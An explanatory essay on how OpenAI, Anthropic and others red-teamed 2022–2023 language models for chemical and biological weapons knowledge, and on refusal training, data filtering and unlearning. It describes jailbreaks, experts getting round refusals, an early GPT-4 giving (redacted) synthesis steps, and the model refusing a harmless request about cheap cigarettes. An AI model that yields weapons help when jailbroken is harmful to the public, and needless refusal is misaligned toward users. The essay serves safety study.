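# Biosecurity red-teaming in the frontier model reports of 2022–2023 and the case for removing hazardous knowledge

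## Red-teaming, refusal training and data filtering before GPT-4

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers turn them into assistants that answer questions, write code and summarise research. Text that teaches a model much of published science also teaches it some information relevant to weapons. In 2022 and 2023 the companies behind the leading models, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, began asking specialists in biology, chemistry and weapons to find out how much of this their models had learned. This kind of testing is called red-teaming. People try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer learns where it fails, and in expert red-teaming those people are specialists in the relevant field. The developers reported their findings in system cards or model cards, which are public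 documents that describe a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards.

The concern covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Hazardous knowledge here means information in a model that could help someone build or use a weapon of mass destruction. The early reports treated that knowledge as the danger, but most of the fixes they described changed what the model would say and left the knowledge in place. Other researchers concluded that the knowledge itself should be removed. Methods for both approaches already existed in 2022, though their developers had designed them for insults, pornography and leaked home addresses.

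### Knowing and saying

The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make it better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. This makes the model knowledgeable but doesn't train it to do what users ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

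OpenAI's remedy was a second training stage, fine-tuning from human feedback, which had three steps. Hired labellers first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 requests, a tiny amount of data compared with the pretraining text. Yet labellers preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Fine-tuning had greatly changed how the model answered, but most of what it knew still came from pretraining.

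Refusal training uses the same methods to teach a model to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) describes this two-stage training and reports that the company fine-tuned GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

Refusal training can change a model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Suppose the pretraining data include a detective novel and a hundred reviews that name the murderer. To avoid spoilers, a bookshop fine-tunes the model on conversations in which the assistant politely declines to name the culprit. The model now refuses when a customer asks who did it. The name is still in the parameters, however, and may come out when another customer asks for an essay on the murderer's unhappy childhood, a request unlike any in the bookshop's examples. A wording that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak.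 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), jailbreaks exist because safety measures that developers add after initial training may not generalise across all inputs.

The bookshop can also add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks the unwanted ones. This works only while the bookshop controls the system. If the developer has released the model with open weights, meaning it has published the parameters, anyone can run the model without the classifier and retrain it to name murderers freely.

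### Taking knowledge out

Knowledge removal targets what a model's parameters encode, either before or after training. Data filtering leaves chosen documents out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns from them. Unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post about its image generator, explains that the company filtered strictly at the start because it could always teach a model more later, but it is "much harder to make the model forget something that it has already learned". DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and OpenAI wanted to keep graphic violence and sexual content out of them. It trained image classifiers, beginning with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category. People then labelled more images to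 correct the classifiers' mistakes, including harmless images they tended to flag and images similar to the violent or sexual ones they tended to miss. OpenAI set the final threshold to catch as much bad material as possible, even if that meant losing good material. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

To see what the filtering did, OpenAI trained two versions of another image model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. It also drew almost only men when asked for a chief executive, whereas the unfiltered version drew men more often than women. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might themselves be biased. Filtering had cut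 the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which supported this explanation.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving the remaining images different weights in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images are then cats, and doubling the weight of every dog image restores the balance. For real images, a second classifier estimated the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one. The image then received the weight *p*/(1 − *p*), so a *p* of 0.8 gave a weight of 4. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% in either direction. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions biases that the filtering classifier may have learned. DALL·E 3 also relied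 on ChatGPT to refuse some requests.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues had made the case for filtering text a year earlier, in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They sought a better method than the usual blocklists, which drop every document containing a forbidden word. Blocklists miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words, and they discard scholarship that quotes those words. Other researchers had also found that blocklists remove a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities.

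The alternative was to filter the documents with a language model. The team, at the Toronto company Cohere, wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of the racist, jingoistic or hateful views it wanted to exclude. It then used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text, to compute log *p*(*t*|*d*), the log-probability that a trigger phrase *t* would follow the opening of a document *d*. A high value means that the phrase is a likely continuation, which suggests that the document expresses similar views. The team removed documents that scored above −4.0 on any phrase, which shrank the dataset by 3.7%.

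Eleven people at the company checked a sample by hand and judged 9.43% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, against 0.66% of those marked to keep. The method therefore found harmful text, but 83.16% of the documents marked for removal were harmless, and another 5.86% reported on hateful views or argued against them. Models pretrained on the filtered text produced less toxic output, as scored by an automated rater, than models pretrained on unfiltered text or text filtered only with a blocklist.

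Models trained on the filtered data did slightly worse on two standard language tests. Ngo and colleagues suggested this was partly because one of the tests contained hate speech, which a filtered model would predict badly. Their follow-up, which used smaller models and only blocklist filtering, gives this explanation little support. After they removed the offending examples, the unfiltered model still led by 48.9% to 46.2% on one test, about the same margin as before. A more important limitation for filtering dangerous science is that smaller models could not sort the documents reliably, so the method needed a large model that had already learned from the unfiltered material.

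None of the trigger phrases concerned weapons, which was typical of the time. Even GPT-4's pretraining filter, as OpenAI described it, targeted erotic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* later cited research in which filtering kept knowledge about biological threats out of a model.

Unlearning grew out of a different complaint. Language models memorise some of their training text, including personal details. In 2021 the chatbot Iruda became the subject of a lawsuit after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. A person may have a legal right to deletion, but a company can hardly pretrain a large model again for each request. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed a cheap substitute. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss

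L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the xₜ are the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage. Lowering L makes each token more predictable from those before it. Jang and colleagues took the passage they wanted gone and adjusted the parameters to raise L instead.

The researchers counted a passage as forgotten once the model could reproduce it no better than it reproduced, on average, text it had never seen. They measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right, and how much of the rest of the passage it produced when given openings of different lengths. On models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, the procedure did little or no damage to general ability. Forgetting many passages at once did real damage, which the researchers reduced by working in batches. Some kinds of text were harder to erase than others.

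This was a large step, because earlier unlearning research had mostly dealt with image classifiers, where the aim might be to forget a whole class such as cats. But the method was still aimed at deleting particular strings of text, such as an address. Technical knowledge is spread across thousands of documents and can be phrased in countless ways, so testing whether a model reproduces a passage cannot show that the underlying knowledge is gone. Researchers took up the unlearning of hazardous knowledge only later. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that unlearning, even when used for privacy, can weaken the privacy of other people in the data.

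### What crowdworkers could and could not test

The largest published red-teaming effort of the period was Anthropic's. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each worker held an open-ended conversation with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic trained a preference model on the workers' choices between replies, then used it to make its assistants safer.

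Ganguli and colleagues compared models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, with four levels of protection. Models fine-tuned from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, as scored by a preference model, but the others showed no such trend. At every size, the most resistant models were those that generated sixteen replies and offered only the two least harmful, though the team thought these tended to avoid harm by being evasive. A model can give the same evasive answer whether or not it has the information, so a low rate of successful attacks is weak evidence of what it knows.

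The workers' judgements were unreliable even on everyday harms. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated how well each attack had worked. Their agreement with the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and rose only to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Most of the attacks in that sample concerned discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonesty and bullying, which a lay person can at least form an opinion about.

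Answers about weapons are harder to judge than insults, which anyone can recognise. Ganguli and colleagues noted that some workers had asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs, and that judging how harmful the replies were required knowledge of weapons or chemistry. Fluent laboratory advice may be correct, subtly wrong or invented, and a reader without training cannot tell which. Some of the addresses the models gave when workers asked for personal details also appeared to be invented. People do not try attacks that they see no opportunity for. The models had trained partly on computer code, yet the team found no attempts to obtain malicious programs.

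A biologist would have to ask whether an answer is accurate and whether it adds anything to what a search engine finds. The second question is about uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than with a baseline such as internet search alone. The exercise could not measure uplift. Anthropic had asked workers how actionable the replies were but got no clear signal. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside organisations that specialise in particular fields, and noted that OpenAI had already picked the red team for DALL·E 2 by area of expertise.

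### A warning from drug discovery

The best-known warning of 2022 about AI and chemical weapons involved drug-discovery software rather than a chatbot. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used machine learning to propose new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited it to talk about how such technology could be misused, which the researchers said they had never considered. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how the company took software that normally penalised predicted toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours the software had proposed 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and others that it predicted to be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the episode in a comment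 in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, and the team briefed the White House science office.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, rightly says that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, but not whether the new structures were toxic. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, called the experiment a wake-up call but noted that established chemical weapons would be easier to produce than untested new ones. Their view carries some weight because the group, which included Invernizzi, works at or with the Swiss laboratory that co-organises the conference.

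Making a weapon from a structure on a screen takes a good deal of chemistry. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes an expert named Kosal, who stressed the skill and materials needed for synthesis and safe handling, and thought novel chemicals would be harder to work with than known ones because nobody has studied their properties. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. Critics would raise the same objection to the claim that a chatbot's answers could make a novice dangerous.

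As remedies, Urbina and colleagues proposed better ethical training for students, a hotline for reporting misuse, and a controlled interface through which outsiders could query models. They also withheld details of their method, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more, according to Ekins in his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Ekins, who runs the company, credits the publication with drawing attention to the problem, but he also asks whether the work should have been published at all.

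## GPT-4, March 2023: what the weapons experts tested and reported

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it brought in specialists to look for dangers that lay testers could not judge, as Ganguli and colleagues had recommended after their crowdworker study. The results are in the system card at the end of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

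GPT-4 had learned far more science than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a semifinal exam from the USA Biology Olympiad, GPT-3.5 scored 43 out of 150, better than about a third of the human contestants. GPT-4 scored 87, better than nearly all of them.

### Who did the testing, and on which model

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. It listed thirteen fields of expertise, including law, education, economics and healthcare. Only chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk relate directly to weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI did not say how many experts worked on each, but presumably far fewer than 50 tested GPT-4 on weapons.

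OpenAI thanked 41 red-teamers by name in the card, without giving their fields, and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. The list includes Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika, who later co-wrote the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI's red team* in the Financial Times. The experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months, and OpenAI paid most of those interviewed about $100 an hour. At 10 to 40 hours each, fifty people would have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, spread over every topic from hate speech to nuclear weapons.

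OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of testers was biased. Most had higher degrees or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this selection process probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

OpenAI and the testers worked in rounds. Paul Röttger, who tested for extremist and violent content, told Smith (2023), in *The risk surface is massive*, that he reported prompts that drew a harmful answer, OpenAI worked on the problem, and he got a refusal when he later tried the same prompt. Such a refusal shows that OpenAI has dealt with that wording, but it is weaker evidence about other wordings. Another tester, Nathan Labenz, recalled in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that late in the project OpenAI supplied a version it expected to refuse every unsafe category of request. That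 version still failed a blunt test question about mass killing. Labenz still supported the launch because he expected the good to far outweigh the bad, but he told OpenAI that it did not have the model under control.

The experts tested several versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI compared two in the card. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch was fine-tuned further to make it helpful and harmless, and included fixes OpenAI had made in the meantime. When OpenAI wrote about GPT-4's risks, it often meant GPT-4-early, because that version showed the dangers with few safeguards. In the weapons section it mostly wrote "the model", so a reader can easily mistake a finding about the early version for a description of the released product.

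Neither version was the base model, the raw result of pretraining. OpenAI said in a footnote that the experts had found the base model hard to use effectively. A base model only continues text, so a chemist who typed in a question might get back ten more questions. The tests therefore showed only what the experts could get from GPT-4 in conversation, which is a minimum for what it had learned in pretraining. Retraining the model on technical material might have drawn out more, but OpenAI placed custom fine-tuning outside the card's scope.

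OpenAI kept revising the online copy of the card until March 2024, but the weapons section stayed the same in substance. The additions include a sentence that dates internal tests of GPT-4-launch to 10 March 2023, four days before release, a longer footnote on one tester's attempt to buy a chemical, and a paragraph on inconsistent refusals, a problem that Shane Jones, a software engineer, had made public. That paragraph concerns DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released later in 2023, so it can't describe what the company knew when it launched GPT-4. OpenAI also changed the reported length of its safety work before the launch from eight months to six, and added that some of the work had begun earlier.

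### GPT-4 against the search engine

The weapons section uses NATO's definition of proliferation, which covers attempts by states or anyone else to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport or transfer nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. The experts tested GPT-4 in those four domains to see whether it could give proliferators the information they need. OpenAI called information one "ingredient" among several. A proliferator would also need materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing often make hard to get, so access to GPT-4 alone would not be enough.

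The red-teamers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines to see whether GPT-4 added anything to what people could already look up. They completed the research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that "a key risk driver" was the model's ability to produce information that is public but hard to find, and to compile it in a form non-experts can understand.

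On this account, GPT-4 was dangerous even though it contained no secret information. Suppose someone wants to restore a rare motorcycle from the 1950s. The facts are scattered across scanned manuals, old magazines and owners' club forums, and a search engine finds them only for someone who knows the right terms. A model trained on all of this material can answer a vaguely worded question with a page of plain instructions. It saves effort partly through the facts it has absorbed and partly through its general skill at selecting and explaining. Knowledge removal could take away the facts, but removing the skill would make the model less useful to everyone else.

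The red-teamers found that GPT-4 could give general information on common routes to such weapons, including past attempts that had succeeded, and on the basic components of a radiological device. It could rework some harmful biochemical compounds already described online and identify mutations that affect how harmful a pathogen is. It could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials and give useful information about premises, equipment and companies. The red-teamers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

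Many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, proposed something impractical, or contained factual errors that could delay or ruin a weapons project. It repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Its mistakes often looked persuasive and were more likely in longer answers. When asked for instructions with several steps, it tended to give vague or wrong ones.

OpenAI judged that the information was most likely to be useful to individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training. These people are also the least able to notice a persuasive mistake. A trained chemist could correct a wrong step but has less need of the model. Whether GPT-4 would have helped or hindered a novice therefore depends on how often its errors would have misled them, and experts could not find that out by questioning the model themselves. The red team did not try to estimate how likely anyone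 was to use GPT-4 for weapons.

The section contains one sample exchange, about where to find published genetic sequences connected with a dangerous toxin. GPT-4-launch answered by naming a public database. OpenAI fairly described the answer as information that is available online and not specific enough to recreate a dangerous substance. But the exchange shows that the launch version still directed people to public information in this field, and that OpenAI had to draw a line between helping people find published material and giving them expert help with weapons.

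### How much weight the comparison can bear

The saving of several hours is the most concrete result in the weapons section, but OpenAI published almost no details to support it. It did not report the questions or how many there were, the number of testers, the completion times or the accuracy scores. It also did not say whether the same person researched each question both with and without GPT-4. If so, a tester who read GPT-4's answer first would have known what to type into a search engine afterward. The phrase "in some cases" is also vague, since it could describe a saving of hours on two questions out of twenty or on eighteen.

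Another difficulty is that the testers were experts, who can tell when an answer is good enough and stop. A novice may stop too early with a wrong answer or keep searching after finding the right one. The finding that GPT-4 saved the testers time therefore does not establish that it would save time for untrained people, who were OpenAI's main worry.

OpenAI later used a better design for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), randomly assigning experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to write detailed rubrics that defined a pass. Earlier in 2024, it had run a trial with GPT-4 itself, which found "at most a mild uplift", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*.

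There is a case for keeping the 2023 questions secret, since a list of good questions about weapons would help bad actors. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with the red-teaming on non-proliferation, wrote at the time that the goal was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. But publishing the number of questions, the times and the error rates would not have revealed anything useful to bad actors.

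These gaps persisted after GPT-4. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests, because model reports often still gave outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard, notes that several developers already share more details privately with government AI safety institutes.

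The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, defined red-teaming and had the standards agency NIST write guidelines for it (*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed recent exercises and the research on them in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found it unclear what the term meant. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". The GPT-4 exercise avoids the harshest form of this criticism because OpenAI wrote that it was not a comprehensive evaluation and described many of its failures, but the exercise was a very weak measurement of uplift.

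### What testers and outsiders made of it

Two weeks after the launch, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a mostly calm reading of the card, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...* (Gaulkin, 2023). Gaulkin spoke to Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had tested GPT-4 for about ten hours, largely in a version without safety measures, to see whether it was much more dangerous than Google. Kahn found the detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" but was not alarmed, and regarded the model as one more tool for malicious people who exist anyway.

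Kahn studies how AI might cause unintended conflict between countries, and she had looked mainly at disinformation, hacking and the poisoning of military data. Her lack of alarm is therefore weaker evidence about chemistry and biology. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester who also tested the model, told Murgia that there was already a significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry. Kahn told Murgia that when she looked into cyberattacks on military systems, she had not expected such detailed instructions. However, she and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer during the months of testing.

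Gaulkin also wrote that no one had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. The remark is consistent with what OpenAI published, but it comes in a passage on Kahn's work, so it may not refer to the search-engine comparison. The OpenAI researchers who had run the weapons tests were not available for comment.

The outside experts in the article mostly agreed with OpenAI about the "ingredients". Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks was glad to see the point made, and noted that GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps from obtaining materials to developing and distributing a weapon. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle, but worried that GPT-4 could speed it up. He praised OpenAI for testing an actual system and reporting the results, whereas earlier policy papers had discussed a future threat.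 He also warned that companies testing their own products face pressure to "shove things under the rug". Aviv Ovadya, another of the red-teamers, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that such testing needed to go further.

### A chemist connects GPT-4 to other software

In one experiment in the card, a red-teamer connected GPT-4 to programs that could search the scientific literature, look up molecules, propose ways to modify them and check whether a supplier sold the result. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that were for sale. OpenAI warned that a user could do the same with a dangerous compound. It also reported that the tester had some difficulty when trying to make a purchase, and called for further investigation of suppliers' checks.

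White told Murgia about work of this kind and said that GPT-4 had proposed a possible chemical weapon at his request. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that red-teamers could not make the model engineer new biochemical substances. The extra software may explain the difference, or White and OpenAI may mean different things by engineering. The drug-discovery experiment of 2022 had made clear that proposing a structure is a much smaller step than making the substance or showing that it is toxic.

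The chemistry test suggests that the danger doesn't lie only in what a model has learned. GPT-4 could use a literature search to read papers that were not in its training data, and filtering that data would not have prevented this. A model that had learned less chemistry might have made poorer use of the papers, but OpenAI did not test that. The problem was already urgent, because within weeks of GPT-4's launch in March 2023, OpenAI released plug-ins, some of which let the model search live websites. The testers who spoke to Murgia were worried about connecting models to outside sources of knowledge.

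### Fixing the answers

The timing of the exercise limited what OpenAI could do with the findings. GPT-4 finished training in the same month that OpenAI began recruiting the experts, so filtering the data in response to their reports would have meant pretraining the model again. Unlearning was then a way to delete memorised passages from far smaller models, which left fine-tuning as the obvious tool.

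Before training GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers and a list of words to find documents that probably contained inappropriate erotic text, and removed them from the pretraining data. It also removed personal information where feasible. It described no filter for weapons, chemistry or biology. But OpenAI kept nearly everything else about the dataset secret, citing competition and safety, so outsiders can't be certain that no such filter existed. The red-teamers' findings suggest that if there was one, it wasn't thorough.

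OpenAI used the experts' work in refusal training, collecting extra data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for the synthesis of dangerous chemicals. It published two responses to one such request. An early version of the model gave steps, which OpenAI redacted, and the launch version declined.

After training with human feedback alone, the model might still comply with harmful requests where the instructions to labellers had been vague. GPT-4-early also refused harmless requests, such as a question about where to find cheap cigarettes. To correct both faults, OpenAI used what it called rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that grade answers by following written instructions, with no special training for the task.

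The bookshop that wants to keep its assistant from naming a murderer could use the method as follows. It collects one pile of requests for the murderer's name and another of harmless questions, such as where the novel is set. The model in training answers a request. The grader then receives the answer, a multiple-choice rubric that a person has written and, optionally, the request. It sorts the answer into one of four classes:

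- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, for instance a rambling one
- an answer with forbidden content
- a safe answer that is not a refusal

A refusal in the desired style earns a reward if the customer asked who the murderer is, but only a safe answer earns one if the customer asked about the setting.

This reward comes on top of the one from the ordinary reward model, which learned from labellers' rankings. In simplified form, the total is

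R = R(labellers) + *w* × R(rules),

where *w* is the weight of the rules. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives 2 points to an answer that names the murderer, because labellers like helpful answers, and 1 point to a polite refusal. The rules give 1 point to the refusal and none to the name. With a weight of 0.5 the name still wins by 2 to 1.5, but with a weight of 3 the refusal wins by 4 to 2. OpenAI computed weights that would overcome unwanted preferences of this sort. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar ones that asked for nothing forbidden, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse those.

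All these steps act only on the model's answers. OpenAI kept developing the approach, and *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) also measured behaviour. It reported an F1 score (a measure that combines two rates in one number) of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback, and attributed the improvement to a better balance between usefulness and safety.

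OpenAI reported that its measures had made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The figure covers all disallowed content, with no separate number for weapons. It also does not measure how much safer GPT-4-launch was than the early version the experts had tested, because the comparison is with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English, and acknowledged that nobody had tested them robustly in other languages.

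OpenAI backed up GPT-4's refusals with monitoring because the refusals could fail. Automated classifiers and human reviewers looked for use that broke OpenAI's policies, and the company could warn, suspend or ban users who kept asking for forbidden content. As it identified new risks, it trained classifiers for them and added them to the monitoring system. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on labellers' attempts to get round its safeguards, which made the model more robust but did not solve the problem of jailbreaks, and it published examples of ones that still worked on the launch version.

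OpenAI conceded in the card's conclusion that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour but that the pretrained model's capabilities "remain latent". The technical report contains some evidence for this. The base and fine-tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. This result makes it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased much science. It can't prove that the weapons knowledge survived intact, because the questions weren't about weapons and OpenAI hadn't trained the model to refuse them.

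OpenAI's answer to the problem was more layers of protection: changes to the model, monitoring of its use, and product design. It wrote that extremely high reliability would become critical as models grew more capable, but it did not propose removing the hazardous knowledge. These protections would work only while OpenAI kept control of the model. Gaulkin raised the possibility of the base version of GPT-4 becoming public, as a Meta model had through a leak earlier that year. "Then all bets are off," Burden said, because anyone with enough resources could fine-tune it on more chemistry.

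## Claude 2, Llama 2 and Gemini: weapons knowledge in the model reports of July to December 2023

On 18 July 2023, four months after GPT-4's launch, Meta publicly released the parameters of Llama 2, including its base model. Anthropic had launched Claude 2 a week earlier, and Google followed with Gemini in December. All three companies tested their models for knowledge relevant to weapons. Anthropic devoted a post to its biology findings, while Meta summarized its results in half a sentence.

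### What Anthropic published with Claude 2

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), describes an internal test of general harmfulness. Anthropic gave its models a large set of harmful prompts, scored the answers automatically and regularly checked the results by hand. By this measure, Claude 2 was twice as good as its predecessor, Claude 1.3, at giving harmless responses. The announcement omits the scores, so a reader can't tell whether harmful answers fell from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. Anthropic also cautioned that no model is immune from jailbreaks, but it did not mention biology or weapons.

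TIME reported that Claude 2 was slightly less biased than earlier models in Anthropic's pre-release tests, and that the tests for lying and harmful content had mixed results.

Anthropic also issued a model card. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, it described such cards as a way to share information about a model's purpose, limitations, training data and performance, and promised one with every future release. Claude 2.1, released later in 2023, was not a new base model, so Anthropic only supplemented the existing card with a short *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*. The appendix covers honesty and the handling of long documents, and includes no weapons tests.

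Anthropic published its detailed findings on biology in a separate post on 26 July, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). "Frontier threats" meant dangers to national security from the most capable models, and biology was the test project.

### Six months with biosecurity experts

The work began with threat models, which describe how harm could occur. Anthropic and its experts had to decide which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate a model's answers would have to be, and how often, to pose a danger. In the 2022 crowdworker study, by contrast, participants chose their own targets and then rated their own success.

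The experts then learned to converse with the model and to jailbreak it. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with them over six months. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, identified the testers as Gryphon Scientific, which later helped OpenAI write rubrics for GPT-4o. For one person, 150 hours is about four weeks of full-time work, but it compares well with the GPT-4 exercise. If OpenAI's experts had divided an estimated 500 to 2,000 hours evenly among their thirteen fields, each field would have received about 40 to 150 hours.

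The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic applied to the public. The model presumably still refused some of their requests, since they had to learn to jailbreak it. If so, the results depended partly on how well they could get round refusals. OpenAI had given its testers an early GPT-4 with minimal safety measures, which makes it easier to see what a model has learned. Anthropic did not name the version it tested, but Claude 2 came out only near the end of the six months, so at least some of the work probably involved earlier models.

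Finally, Anthropic built quantitative tests. It wanted to automate such tests so it could repeat them on later models without bringing the experts back each time. It did not publish the questions or the scores.

### "Likely small today"

The project found that the most capable models could sometimes produce accurate, useful and detailed knowledge at an expert level. This happened often in some of the areas studied, but not in most. Anthropic did not name the areas or give any rates. It saw signs that larger models were more capable in biology, and thought that access to tools could make models more capable.

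Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could let a bad actor work faster than with internet access alone, and do things they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risk would become real in two to three years.

These are claims about uplift, but Anthropic described no experiment that measured it. In the same post, it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it wanted to run repeatedly in future. Experts therefore seem to have judged the effects small by reading the model's answers, without even the limited baseline OpenAI had when it compared GPT-4 with search engines.

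Anthropic noted that someone often has to combine many accurate pieces of information to cause harm. One alarming answer is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose that restoring an old motorcycle takes ten steps, that a model describes each step correctly with probability *p*, and that a single mistake ruins the engine. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is *p*¹⁰, which is about 3% when *p* is 0.7, 35% when it is 0.9 and 90% when it is 0.99. A model can thus seem useless for a long time, then become useful quite suddenly after a modest improvement in each answer.

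The example is too simple in two ways. A restorer who hears the engine misfire can ask again, so success is more likely than the formula implies. But knowing how to use a spanner is tacit knowledge that perfect instructions would not supply.

### Knowledge that is not on Google

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented the same project to a Senate subcommittee the day before. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm need knowledge that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had studied whether AI systems could fill in the harder steps, and he reported that they could fill in some, but "incompletely and unreliably". In his spoken remarks, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, Amodei added that the scarcity of this knowledge helped protect people from attacks.

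This went further than OpenAI's account of GPT-4, which had emphasised information that is public but hard to find. Amodei did not explain how a model could have learned something that textbooks omit. Its training data might have included specialist papers that an ordinary search does not turn up. TIME reported that most of Claude 2's training text came from the internet, with some from licensed datasets and some from workers. Alternatively, the model might have worked out the missing step by combining ordinary scientific knowledge.

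Whether removing hazardous knowledge is practical depends on where the model gets it. If the knowledge comes from a few thousand specialist papers, a developer could leave them out of the pretraining data. If a capable model can infer the same knowledge from general biology, the developer would have to remove so much that the model would be of little use to medical students. Anthropic published nothing in 2023 that settles which is closer to the truth.

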